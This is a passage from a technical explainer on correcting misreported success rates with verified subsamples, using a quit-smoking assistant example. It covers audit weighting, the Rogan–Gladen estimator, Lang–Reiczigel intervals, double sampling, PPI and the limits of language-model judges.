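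They used each person's rank instead of the reported number. Someone whose reported weight is higher than that of 70% of respondents gets the weight at the same rank among people NHANES measured. This requires only that people who report higher weights really are heavier on average, and that both surveys cover the same population. It does not help with yes-or-no reports, because assuming that two populations have the same distribution of true outcomes would then mean assuming that they have the same θ, the number the operator wants to find.

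Suppose the assistant's operator tells the 400 selected users about the test before asking whether they quit, and their false-positive rate drops from 10% to 5%. The other 9,600 users, who weren't told, still have a rate of 10%. Applying the 5% rate to their reports would overstate success by more than four points, even though the operator drew the 400 at random from the same population. Borrowing a 5% rate from another study would cause the same error.

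The simplest way to avoid this is to collect everyone's report first and select people for testing afterwards. The operator could instead warn all 10,000 users that it will test some of them, which may also make the reports more accurate. It would then have to keep giving the warning, since error rates from warned users do not apply to later users who expect no check. Repeated surveys make it harder to keep the tests unexpected, because someone tested at three months may well expect another test at six.

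### Why checking suspicious cases misleads

Operators often prefer to audit the cases that look most interesting, such as conversations with unusually high ratings or ones where something seems to have gone wrong. This can be a good use of money, but the audited cases then don't represent the rest.

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for companies choosing between versions of a service, such as several chatbots. A language model scores every conversation from 0 to 1, and human experts audit some of them. The scores take the place of user reports, and the same reasoning applies to both.

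In their example, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the audited outcome always equals the score, so the true average outcome is 0.5. The company audits every case that scores above 0.5 and very few of the others. Almost all audited cases therefore score between 0.5 and 1, and their average outcome is close to 0.75. The estimate is too high by nearly 0.25, and further audits under the same policy do not reduce the error. If high scores had instead gone with low outcomes, the estimate would have been too low by the same amount.

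Such a policy can also lead the company to choose the worse of two versions of the service. Ao and colleagues add a second version, with a true average of 0.625, that does very well on cases with low scores and badly on cases with high scores. The company mostly audits cases with high scores, so it sees an average near 0.25 for this version and near 0.75 for the first, and chooses the first.

### Weighting by the audit probability

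To correct the estimate, the operator must know each case's **audit probability** (π), its chance of being selected for verification. The operator then weights each audited case by 1/π. A case with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten cases when it is audited, so on average every case counts once.

Suppose the company audits all cases above 0.5 and a random 10% of the rest. Of 1,000 cases, it audits 500 high ones with an average outcome of 0.75 and 50 low ones with an average of 0.25. The plain average of these 550 is 0.70. If each audited low case is instead given a weight of 10, the high cases contribute 500 × 0.75 = 375 and the low ones contribute 50 × 0.25 × 10 = 125. Dividing the total of 500 by 1,000 cases gives the correct average of 0.5.

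Error rates can be repaired in the same way. Suppose the assistant's operator tests 10% of the users who report quitting and 2% of those who do not. With a perfect test, the expected results are:

| | Users | Tested | Abstinent | Smoking | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reports quitting** | 2,700 | 270 | 190 | 80 | 10 |
| **Does not report quitting** | 7,300 | 146 | 2 | 144 | 50 |

Without weights, 80 of the 224 smokers in the sample claim to have quit, which suggests that f is 36%. Weighting gives the correct values for both f and sensitivity. The 80 stand for 800 smokers and the other 144 stand for 7,200, so f is 800 / 8,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is 1,900 / 2,000, or 95%.

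Large weights make an estimate unstable. The sensitivity estimate here depends on how many abstainers are drawn from the people who did not report quitting. The expected number is two, and each counts as 50 people. If the draw included four, the estimated sensitivity would fall to 90%. Ao and colleagues derive an upper limit on the cost of reaching a reliable decision, and this limit rises steeply as the smallest audit probability falls. Actual costs can be much lower than this worst-case limit.

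Every case needs some chance of being audited. If the operator never tested people who say they still smoke, it would learn nothing about how many of them had quit, and weighting the audited cases could not fill that gap. Ao and colleagues warn that an adequate overall audit rate can hide this problem, because the audits may skip a whole language or type of customer. They recommend a minimum audit rate for each language and customer type.

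The decision to audit may depend on anything the operator can see at the time, including the report, but not on the hidden outcome. An operator that tests whoever volunteers breaks this rule, because successful quitters are more likely to come forward. The operator must also record each audit probability when it makes the decision, since it may be unable to reconstruct it once the selection rule changes.

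Results often arrive late, especially from mailed tests. If smokers take longer to return them, an estimate based on the tests received so far will be too favourable. Ao and colleagues widen the interval around the estimate to allow for the largest effect that the pending audits could have. The extra width shrinks as more cases come in, provided the backlog does not keep growing, but tests that never come back are a harder problem.

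### Where to spend the audits

If the operator may choose the audit probabilities, it should set them higher where reports are less reliable. Let g be the average squared difference between the true outcome and the report, (Y − F)², within a group of similar cases. The uncertainty that comes from auditing only some cases depends on the average of g/π. For a fixed number of audits, this average is smallest when

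π is proportional to √g

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman's 1934 work on survey sampling. Because of the square root, audit rates differ less than reliability does. If g is five times as large in one group as in another, the first group's audit rate should be about 2.24 times the second's.

For yes-or-no reports, (Y − F)² is 1 when the report is wrong and 0 when it is right, so g is the share of wrong reports. In the running example, about 30% of the users who report quitting are wrong, compared with 1.4% of those who do not. Following the rule means testing the first group at about 4.7 times the rate of the second. With 400 tests, that is 9.4% of the people who report quitting and 2.0% of the others, which is close to the design in the table above. This allocation reduces the variance due to limited testing by about 40% compared with 400 tests drawn at random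 from everyone.

This allocation is best for estimating θ. It also improves the estimate of f, because the operator expects to catch about 75 false claims instead of 32. But it makes the estimate of sensitivity less certain, because fewer tests go to the people who could have unreported successes.

The operator does not know g at the start, so Ao and colleagues estimate it from the audits completed so far, update the audit probabilities as they go, and never let them fall below a fixed minimum. In simulations with four versions of a service, where an audit cost 20 times as much as a score, this method chose a version about as accurately as auditing every case with the same probability, and reduced the total cost by 48% to 50%.

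The saving depends on how much reliability varies and how quickly the operator can learn where it is low. In another simulation, the variance of the difference between score and outcome was five times as high in half of the cases as in the other half. Auditing by the rule saved 21.2% when the variances were known in advance, but only 7.8% when the algorithm had to learn them.

Ao and colleagues also tested their method on customer support tickets, where it chose between three combinations of language model and prompt. It picked the best one in all 40 trials and reduced audit costs by about 90%. The saving largely follows from the design, since they set the audit rate at 10% and compared the cost with auditing everything. The choice was also easy, because all three combinations classified tickets about equally well and their scores differed mainly in the penalty for long answers, which a computer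 can calculate without an expert.

The method did worse when the options were close. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations for comparing language models, it identified the best of six models in 32% of trials. A third test compared six ways of handling support tickets. The two best options were tied and led the next by about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method chose one of the two best in 75% of trials when experts audited about 6% of cases, and in 85% when they audited about half.

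## Correcting a reported rate with estimated error rates

With estimates of Se and f from the verified subsample, the operator can solve the identity p = f + J·θ for the true rate:

θ = (p − f) / (Se − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. Subtracting f removes the successes that users would report even if nobody had quit. Dividing by J then corrects for the reported rate changing less than the true rate does.

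For the quit-smoking assistant, the 400 tests give Se = 76/80 = 0.95 and f = 32/320 = 0.10. Of the 10,000 users, 27% report success, so the estimate is (0.27 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.20. This matches the true rate exactly only because the test counts equal their expected values.

### How errors in the inputs add up

The usual way to find the uncertainty of such an estimate is the delta method, which is based on how much the estimate changes when each input changes slightly. Differentiating the formula shows that a small error in p changes the estimate of θ by 1/J times that error. The multiplier is −θ/J for an error in Se and −(1 − θ)/J for an error in f.

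Each input is a simple proportion, so its variance is the proportion times one minus the proportion, divided by the number of people behind it. Call the numbers of verified successes and failures m₁ and m₀. If the three inputs are independent, the operator can square the multipliers, multiply them by the variances and add:

Var(θ) ≈ [p(1 − p)/N + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²·f(1 − f)/m₀] / J²

The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the random error in the estimate. For the assistant, with m₁ = 80 and m₀ = 320, it comes to 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points:

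| Input | Estimate | Its standard error (points) | Multiplier | Resulting error in θ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported rate p | 27% | 0.44 | 1.18 | 0.52 |
| Sensitivity Se | 95% | 2.44 | −0.24 | 0.57 |
| False-positive rate f | 10% | 1.68 | −0.94 | 1.58 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from f, even though it was estimated from four times as many people as Se. Smokers make up 80% of the users, so a small error in the estimate of how often they misreport affects the correction of many reports.

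The formula treats the reports and the tests as independent samples, but in the example the 400 tested users are among the 10,000. The operator can remove this overlap by computing p from the 9,600 untested users, which leaves the standard error at 0.018.

The 400 tests alone have a standard error of 0.020. Reaching 0.018 with tests alone would take about 517 of them, so the 10,000 reports add as much precision as roughly 117 extra tests. Unlimited reports would lower the standard error only to 0.017. The gain is small partly because the estimator uses the tests only to estimate the error rates and ignores that 80 of the 400 had quit. The estimators in the next section, which use the difference between report and truth, also use that count.

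### When the reports are too poor to help

If instead 60% of abstainers and 40% of smokers say they quit, J is 0.2 and the reported rate is 44%. The sum inside the brackets nearly triples, but J² in the denominator changes more, falling from 0.72 to 0.04. The standard error rises to 0.125, and the 95% interval runs from −4% to 44%. The tests alone still have a standard error of 0.020, so the operator would get a more precise estimate by using only the tests.

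Knowing the error rates more precisely would not change that advice. Even if the operator knew Se and f exactly, 10,000 such reports would still give a standard error of 0.025.

Lee and colleagues work out how good the cheap judgments must be before correcting them beats using the verified cases alone. With unlimited judgments and a large random subsample, correction wins when

θ(1 − θ) ≥ [(1 − θ)·f(1 − f) + θ·Se(1 − Se)] / J²

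If both kinds of user err equally often, this means reports must be right at least 85% of the time when the true rate is 50%, and at least 89% when it is 20%. The running example meets this requirement.

Many language-model judges are not accurate enough. Lee and colleagues measured seven of them on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and all seven fell short. Votes partly reflect taste, which may limit how well any judge can match them. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where the judging is easier.

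Chen and colleagues demonstrate the failure, also on Chatbot Arena votes, using judges whose J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46 and a random 10% of the votes (about 40 to 50) as the verified cases. The 90% intervals from the Rogan–Gladen estimator were on average 76 to 96 percentage points wide. The verified votes alone would have given intervals about 25 points wide by the standard formula.

J is estimated from the verified cases, so the estimate may be too uncertain to rely on. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler estimated a J of 0.09 for one judge grading one model's answers to biology questions, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25. The interval includes 0, so the judge's grades may carry no information about which answers were correct. The corrected intervals for that model's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 1.

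Matthias Greiner showed in 2003 that a corrected rate can be less accurate than the raw one. In the running example, the raw rate of 27% is off by seven points. The variance formula gives the corrected estimate a standard error of more than seven points if the operator tests fewer than about two dozen people.

### Estimates below 0% or above 100%

The formula can give an estimate below 0% or above 100%. When Se is larger than f, the estimate is negative if the reported rate is below the estimated f, and above 100% if the reported rate exceeds the estimated Se. With the poor reports above, the true f is 40% and the reported rate is 44%, so the estimate is negative whenever more than 44% of the tested smokers claimed success, which would happen in about one draw in 13.

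A corrected rate is much more likely to fall below zero when the verified group is small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether recommended items existed in a catalogue, then corrected the results with error rates estimated from human labels. For the film catalogue, it estimated specificity from only three items, so the estimate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Three of the four corrected rates fell below zero, and the study kept the raw rates as its main result.

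The HIV survey that Edwards and colleagues analyse nearly has the same problem. Their corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The estimate would be about −1% if two of the 32 uninfected people in the outside study had tested positive instead of one, and 5.7% if none had. To adjust for the 19 participants who refused the test, Edwards and colleagues weighted the others to resemble the full sample before correcting the rate, but this raised the estimate only to 2.5%.

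Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with 0% and an estimate above 100% with 100%. In *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) had to do this for 4% of about a million simulated data sets, a share that depends on the settings they chose. They warn that an impossible estimate can also mean that the error rates do not apply to the people being studied, in which case it may be better not to correct the reported rate until the analyst has found out why.

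An estimate of zero may likewise reflect the reports more than the outcome. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an automated quality check on an agent that takes food and drink orders. The check flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects. If a flag counts as a report of a defect, p is 0 and the formula gives zero or less for any f. The check covered only crashes and a few fixed rules, so it could not detect these defects, and rescaling its output could not recover them.

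A few flags would not have established the defect rate either, because Zhang, Wang and Lei had not measured the false-positive rate, f. For example, if a check with a sensitivity of 20% flags 10% of conversations, the corrected defect rate is 50% if f is zero but 33% if f is 5%.

### The Lang–Reiczigel interval

The ordinary variance formula badly understates the uncertainty when the subsample is small and contains no misreports. Suppose the operator tests 20 people, 4 abstinent and 16 smoking, and all of them reported their status correctly. With the error rates of the running example, a group with this makeup would contain no misreports about 15% of the time. The estimated Se is 100% and the estimated f is 0%, so the corrected rate equals the reported 27%. Both error-rate terms in the variance are zero, as if the 20 tests had proved that users never misreport, and the 95% interval runs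 only from 26.1% to 27.9%.

Bootstrap resampling does not help, because no resample of 16 truthful smokers contains a false claim. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) gives the same warning about bootstrap intervals when sensitivity or specificity is close to 1.

Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel proposed a remedy in 2014. For a 95% interval, the analyst adds about two successes and two failures to the reports, then adds one correct and one incorrect report to each verified group. In the 20-test example, Se becomes 5/6 instead of 4/4, and f becomes 1/18 instead of 0/16. The analyst uses these adjusted values in the estimator and the variance formula, shifts the center of the interval slightly, and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1.

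For the 20 tests, the interval is 16% to 45%, which includes the true 20%. With the full 400 tests, the adjustment widens the interval only slightly, from 16.6%–23.4% to 16.4%–23.5%.

In simulations by Flor and colleagues, the method's interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Four older intervals, most of which treat the error rates as known, fell well short of that. A Bayesian interval that they recommend performed about as well as the method's interval and cannot produce impossible values.

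Hársfalvi (2025), in *Handling misclassification in statistical analysis*, tested the Lang–Reiczigel interval on 5,625 combinations of true rate, error rates and sample sizes, and found coverage below 94% in only 12. In a separate comparison using Flor and colleagues' settings, the lowest coverage was 88.4% for the Bayesian interval and 92.6% for Lang–Reiczigel. Reiczigel supervised the thesis, but its main purpose was to promote Hársfalvi's own newer interval, which is usually shorter when the true rate is below 20%.

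One of Hársfalvi's examples shows how little a large sample helps when the test's error rates are estimated from few verified cases. Researchers in Uganda tested 11,862 dairy cattle for tuberculosis, and 6% were positive. The error rates were estimated from 10 infected and 12 uninfected animals. The corrected prevalence is 7.5%, with a Lang–Reiczigel interval of 0% to 14.7% and an interval of 0% to 11.6% by Hársfalvi's own method.

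### Dividing the checks between successes and failures

Lee and colleagues combine the Rogan–Gladen estimator with the Lang–Reiczigel interval to estimate how often a language model's answers are correct from another model's grades. In simulations with 1,000 graded answers and 200 human-checked ones, their intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values of the true accuracy. They also estimated how often each of six models won on Chatbot Arena. Those intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

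To narrow the intervals without more human labels, they choose how many of the checked cases should be true successes and how many true failures. When both error rates are small, the best ratio is approximately

m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1)·√(f / (1 − Se))

More checks therefore go to the outcome that is more common and more often misreported. Since f and Se are unknown at the start, Lee and colleagues first check about ten cases of each kind, roughly estimate the two error rates, and use the formula to divide the remaining checks.

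For the quit-smoking assistant, the ratio is 2.70 × 1.41, or about 3.8 smokers for every abstainer. Out of 400 tests, 83 would go to abstainers and 317 to smokers. A random sample is expected to contain 80 and 320, so the rule gains nothing over random sampling here. It does avoid an even split of 200 each, which would raise the standard error from 0.018 to 0.021, slightly higher than that of 400 random tests with no reports.

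The rule suits benchmarks, where someone may already have a pool of answers known to be right or wrong. An operator cannot pick out abstainers before testing them. It could test more of the users who say they quit, since about 70% of them really have. But it would then have to weight the results by the audit probability, and the simple variance formula would no longer hold.

### When the true rate changes

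Tests are expensive, so an operator will want to reuse the same error rates for later reports. The Rogan–Gladen estimator allows this even if the true rate has changed, as long as the chance that a user reports success depends only on the true outcome. Abstainers must still report success 95% of the time and smokers 10% of the time, however many there are of each.

Suppose that in January more determined people sign up and the true quit rate rises to 30%. The reported rate becomes 35.5%, and the old error rates still give the correct estimate, (0.355 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.30. If the operator instead assumed that, as before, 70% of people who reported quitting and 1.4% of people who reported not quitting had really quit, the estimate would be 26%. It would be too low because those percentages change with the true rate.

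Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. They held the true accuracy at 50% and drew the checked cases from sets with accuracies between 25% and 75%. Of the estimates they tried, only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which advocates a rival method, reached the same result. When 30% or 70% of the checked cases were successes, compared with about 51% of the cases under study, the rival method was off by 14 points, while the average bias of the Rogan–Gladen estimate was below 0.7 points. The rival method needed fewer checked cases when the two sets matched.

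These tests show that the algebra works when the condition holds, but they do not check whether it holds. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar comments, and corrected the results for 65,704 pairs of comments. None of the pairs that people had checked came from two human reviewers. The study applied the same error rates to such pairs anyway, calling this a "plausible but untested assumption".

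A quit-smoking assistant could easily break the condition by helping people cut down. Smokers who have nearly quit are probably more likely to say they have quit than smokers who have changed nothing. Suppose 30% of near-quitters and 5% of other smokers claim success. If a fifth of smokers are near-quitters, f is 10%, as in the running example. Now suppose the assistant coaches users to cut down gradually, and the near-quitters' share of smokers doubles while the true quit rate stays at 20%. Then f rises to 15% and the reported rate to 31%. Using the old error rates, the operator would estimate that 24.7% had quit and wrongly conclude that the quit rate had risen by almost five points.

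Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups that may report differently, correcting each group's reported rate, and then combining the corrected rates. Edwards and colleagues give similar advice. But each group needs its own tests, and dividing the 400 among four equal groups would leave only about 20 abstainers in each. The operator must also be able to tell the groups apart, and for most users the only evidence of how much they have cut down is their own report.

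## Correcting a reported rate by the average error in the subsample

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the error rates from the columns of the test results. The operator can instead use the rows, which show how often each kind of report is true: 76 of the 108 tested users who said they had quit really had, and so had 4 of the other 292. If the operator applies these shares to everyone's reports, it gets

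0.27 × 76/108 + 0.73 × 4/292 = 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.20

This is the estimate from Tenenbein's 1970 design, which statisticians call **double sampling**. The design is now used well beyond medicine. *Adjusting for Misclassification* (2013) calls it a popular approach and proposes a new design for an annual American farm survey, whose organisers had previously assumed that they never misclassified a farm.

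### Adjusting the tested users' rate

Call the two shares a₁ (for reports of success) and a₀ (for all other reports). Among all users, θ = a₀ + (a₁ − a₀)·p. In the subsample, the same equation links the tested users' true rate, θₙ, to their reported rate, pₙ. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

θ = θₙ + (a₁ − a₀)·(p − pₙ)

The operator therefore starts with the rate that the tests found and adjusts it for having tested, by chance, too many or too few people who say they quit. Suppose the 400 tested users include 120 such people instead of the expected 108, and the tests show that 84 of them have quit, as have 4 of the other 280. The tested rate is then 88/400, or 22%. But 30% of the tested users reported quitting, compared with 27% of all users. Each extra percentage point of claimants raises the tested rate by about 0.69 points, because 70% of claimants have quit and only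 1.4% of the others have. The operator subtracts 3 × 0.69, or about two points, and gets 19.9%.

Replacing a₁ − a₀ with a number λ that the operator can choose gives a whole family of estimators:

θ = θₙ + λ·(p − pₙ)

With λ = 0, the operator ignores the untested users' reports. With λ = 1, the formula becomes p − (pₙ − θₙ), which is the reported rate minus the average error in the subsample. In the running example, the tested users' quit rate is 27% by self-report and 20% by test, so the average error is 7 points. Subtracting that from the reported 27% leaves 20%.

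Anastasios Angelopoulos and four colleagues published the λ = 1 version in 2023 as **prediction-powered inference** (PPI). They designed it for machine-learning predictions that stand in for expensive measurements, but it works the same way with user reports. Mani, Xu and colleagues point out in *No Free Lunch* (2025) that survey statisticians already knew the method as the difference estimator.

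The Rogan–Gladen estimator belongs to the same family when Se and f come from the same tests. The tested users then satisfy pₙ = f + J·θₙ exactly. Subtracting this from p = f + J·θ and dividing by J gives the formula above with λ = 1/J, which is 1.18 in the running example. In the unlucky draw, λ = 1 gives 19.0% and Rogan–Gladen gives 18.4%, because both subtract too much.

### The most precise λ

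When there are so many reports that p is almost exact, the variance of the estimate is

[Var(Y) − 2λ·Cov(Y, F) + λ²·Var(F)] / n

The variance is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, F) / Var(F), the slope of a regression of outcomes on reports. Cov(Y, F) is the covariance, which measures how strongly reports and outcomes vary together. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) proposed estimating this λ from the data, so that the method relies less on the predictions when they are poor.

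For the smokers, the covariance is θ(Se − p) = 0.136 and the variance of the reports is p(1 − p) = 0.197, so the best λ is 0.69, which is again a₁ − a₀. Chen and colleagues prove that the two approaches agree in large samples whenever both outcome and report are yes-or-no. For such data, PPI++ gives the same large-sample results as Tenenbein's design, which is half a century older.

The table compares standard errors for 400 tests and the reports of the 9,600 untested users. The last two columns use the poor reports from the previous section, where 60% of abstainers and 40% of smokers say they quit.

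| Estimator | λ, running example | Standard error | λ, poor reports | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 0 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.18 | 0.018 | 5 | 0.125 |
| PPI | 1 | 0.015 | 1 | 0.030 |
| Best λ | 0.69 | 0.013 | 0.13 | 0.020 |

The operator would need about 915 tests to reach 0.013 using tests alone. With Rogan–Gladen, the 400 tests gave only as much precision as a little over 500 tests would give alone.

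With poor reports, setting λ = 1 gives a worse estimate than ignoring the reports. In general, when reports are plentiful, λ = 1 improves on using the tests alone only if the best λ is above 0.5. Rogan–Gladen does far worse because it multiplies the random difference between p and pₙ by five.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the reports are perfect, and that no standard estimator is more precise than the estimator with the best λ. They also show that estimating θ, Se and f together by maximum likelihood from all the data is as precise as using the best λ. Rogan–Gladen therefore loses precision by leaving out how many of the tested users had quit, not by using Se and f.

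### The cost of estimating λ

An operator that knew the best λ could never do worse than with the tests alone, but in practice it must estimate λ from the same few tests. Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote that their intervals always improve on those from the verified data alone, but Mani and colleagues show that this guarantee holds only as the number of verified cases becomes large.

For normally distributed data, Mani and colleagues find that estimating λ improves the estimate only if the correlation between report and truth is above 1/√(n − 2). That threshold is 0.05 with 400 tests and 0.24 with 20. The correlation in the running example is 0.77, so the reports help with either number of tests. For the poor reports it is 0.16, so the operator would need more than 40 tests for the reports to improve the estimate. The formula is only a rough guide for yes-or-no data, for which they give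 a longer one.

Using the same tests to estimate both λ and θ also introduces a small bias and can make the usual interval too narrow. Analysts can avoid this by cross-fitting. They split the tests in half, estimate λ from one half and θ from the other, swap the halves, and average the two results. But each λ is then estimated from half as many tests, which raises the threshold for 20 tests to 0.35.

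The Chatbot Arena votes on which Rogan–Gladen did badly show that this correction may help little. Chen and colleagues' intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide when they estimated the best λ, and 35 to 44 points with λ = 1. The verified votes alone gave intervals about 25 points wide, so the judges' opinions on the other 90% of the votes did not visibly help.

Ratings with more than two levels raise another problem, because a single λ treats each extra star as the same improvement in the true outcome. Chen and colleagues simulated ratings of 1, 2 and 3 whose true average outcomes were 1, 2 and a number between 3 and 9. The intervals from PPI and PPI++ still contained the truth about as often as they should have, but they were wider than necessary when the average outcome for a rating of 3 was large. Estimating the average outcome separately for each rating gave narrower intervals.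 An operator with star ratings could use this method if it had enough tests at every level.

### How many tests the reports can replace

With unlimited reports and the best λ, the variance is Var(Y)·(1 − ρ²)/n, where ρ is the correlation between report and truth. The tests alone have a variance of Var(Y)/n. The reports can therefore make the verified subsample worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times its actual size. For the smokers, ρ² is 0.136² / (0.16 × 0.197), or about 0.59, and the limit is 2.4. The 10,000 reports already achieve 2.3, so collecting a million would add almost nothing.

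Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased estimator can beat this limit if it uses only yes-or-no outcomes and yes-or-no reports from random samples. Only very accurate reports can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. For 400 tests to give the same precision as 4,000, ρ² would have to be 0.9. Even if every abstainer reported truthfully, that would require the false-positive rate to fall from 10% to about 2%.

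Dorner and colleagues asked whether an existing language model can replace human labels when developers evaluate a newer and possibly better one. In their main theorem, they prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. Such a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge flags all 100 wrong answers but also 100 correct ones. The judge is right 90% of the time, as often as the model, but half of its flags are wrong. With these counts, ρ² is 0.44, so each human label is worth at most 1.8 labels used without the judge.

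Dorner and colleagues often measured even smaller savings. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the savings from yes-or-no judgments exceeded a factor of two only when the leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 replaced human experts in comparing chatbot answers, the factor stayed below two for all six models.

The theorem's factor-of-two limit applies when users' reports are right no more often than the assistant succeeds. Swapping the labels "success" and "failure" leaves ρ² unchanged, so the limit also applies when reports are right no more often than the assistant fails. The smoking example exceeds two because its reports are right 91% of the time, while the assistant succeeds 20% of the time and fails 80%. If the reports were right only 75% of the time, they could at best halve the number of tests, even though 75% is far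 above the assistant's success rate.

Users can beat this standard when the outcome is easier to observe than to achieve. For example, people generally know whether they still smoke, even if they find it hard to quit. This advantage shrinks as a system improves. If a booking agent succeeded for 95% of its users and their error rates were the same as the smokers', their reports would be right slightly less than 95% of the time. The limit would then apply, and the reports could increase the effective number of tests by a factor of only 1.7.

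Dorner and colleagues also warn that high agreement between reports and outcomes does not guarantee that fewer checks are needed. Suppose the booking agent succeeds 95% of the time, and 95% of users report success whether or not they have a booking. The reports are right 90.5% of the time, and the reported rate is exactly correct. But the reports carry no information about which bookings failed, and the operator doesn't know that their average error is zero. Estimating that error takes as many checks as measuring the success rate directly.

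### Why misleading reports do not bias the estimate

The formula does not require users to report honestly. If the operator picks the tested users at random, θₙ equals θ on average and pₙ equals p on average, so the adjustment λ·(p − pₙ) is zero on average for any fixed λ.

Suppose every user said the opposite of the truth, so that 80% claimed to have quit. The estimate with λ = 1 would still average 20%. Its standard error, however, would be 0.040, twice that of the tests alone, and the operator would need roughly four times as many tests to make up for it. (An operator that tuned λ would find that the best value was about −1 and get a very precise estimate, since a report that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right.)

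Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, prove a stronger result. They use a language model's ratings of online comments, corrected by human labels, to measure patterns such as whether toxicity rises as a discussion goes on. Their estimate of any total, and therefore any rate, is exactly unbiased if each comment has a known, nonzero chance of being sent to human raters and that chance depends only on the model's scores and labels already collected. This holds even if the scores are chosen to mislead, using knowledge of the human labels. Such scores can only increase the number of labels needed. They add that PPI++ is unbiased in the same sense if the analyst does not use the audited labels to tune λ.

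When audit probabilities differ, the operator must weight each error by 1/π, as it did for the error rates. In the earlier design, where the operator tests 10% of the users who report quitting and 2% of the others, the weighted errors are 800 false claims and 100 unreported successes. The average error is (800 − 100) / 10,000, or 7 points, and the corrected rate is 20%. Without the weights, the average error among the 416 tested users would be 19 points and the corrected rate about 8%.

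The guarantee covers the estimate's average over many possible draws, but it does not ensure that a confidence interval from one draw is wide enough. In Yue and Vance's simulated audits with 250 human labels, the 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true value 89% of the time on average, and only 55% in the worst case. Most of the failures involved trends that depend heavily on a few comments, which a small uniform sample rarely includes. A simple quit rate is much easier to estimate because it gives every user equal weight.

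Refusals are a bigger problem for a quit-smoking assistant, because the proof assumes that every selected case yields a label. In the COSTED trial, 100 of the 186 people who claimed to have quit declined the breath test. An operator facing such refusals knows whom it selected but not how likely each person was to agree, so it lacks the probabilities that the correction needs.

### When the tested users come from a different population

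The guarantee also no longer holds when an operator reuses old tests for new users. *Causal Judge Evaluation* compares Rogan–Gladen with a calibration method that works like double sampling. It learns the average true outcome at each level of a judge's score, then applies those averages to new scores. When the checked cases had the same success rate as the cases under study, the calibration method's typical error was 0.9 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for Rogan–Gladen. But when the success rates differed, the calibration method was badly biased and Rogan–Gladen was not, as the previous section described.

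The first comparison somewhat overstates the calibration method's advantage, because that method used the judge's full score, while Rogan–Gladen needs yes-or-no judgments, so the score was cut at a threshold. In a related test, the calibration method's intervals were nine times narrower. When Chen and colleagues gave both kinds of estimator the same yes-or-no votes, PPI++ intervals were about three times narrower than Rogan–Gladen's. If users answer only yes or no, the operator has no finer score to use.

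The reversal occurs because the right λ depends on why the reported rates differ. In a random subsample, p and pₙ differ only by chance, and one extra point of claimants usually means about 0.69 extra points of abstainers. If the reported rate differs because the true rate has changed, and the error rates are constant, each extra point of true success raises the reported rate by J, or 0.85 points. The operator then has to divide by 0.85, which is the same as setting λ to 1.18.

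In the January example, true abstinence rises to 30% and the reported rate to 35.5%. With the old tests, the choice of λ gives these estimates:

| Estimator | λ | Estimate for January (true rate 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best λ from the old tests | 0.69 | 25.9% |
| PPI | 1 | 28.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.18 | 30.0% |

Rogan–Gladen still works when the subsample has too many abstainers, but double sampling is better when it has too many claimants. If the operator tests 10% of claimants and 2% of other users but forgets the weights, the shares of true reports are still correct, because the operator chose users by their reports and calculated the share separately for each kind of report. The double-sampling estimate is therefore still 20%. Rogan–Gladen without weights gives −14%, because the subsample contains far too many smokers who claim to have quit.

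*Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends checking 50 to 200 fresh cases before applying an old calibration to a new system. If the calibration still holds, their true outcomes should match its predictions on average. In the paper's main experiment, a calibration learned from one chatbot's answers passed this check for three other versions but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose quality it overestimated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The "true" scores came from GPT-5 instead of people, so the experiment shows that one model's scores can predict another's, which may be easier than predicting what happened to a user.

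The January error of about four points is harder to detect than an error of 0.31. With 100 fresh tests, the average difference between outcome and prediction would have a standard error of 2.7 points, and the operator would detect the error in only about one sample in three. The operator could instead drop the old tests and combine the 100 new ones with January's reports, which would give an estimate centred on the true 30%, also with a standard error of about 2.7 points.

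## Comparing groups or system versions that misreport differently

Operators often care less about an assistant's success rate than about how it compares with an alternative. They may ask whether version B helps more people than version A, or whether people who got the assistant did better than people who got a leaflet. If the groups misreport differently, the errors can inflate one group's reports more than the other's. Even if both groups misreport in the same way, the errors change the size of the difference between them.

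### Graded reports

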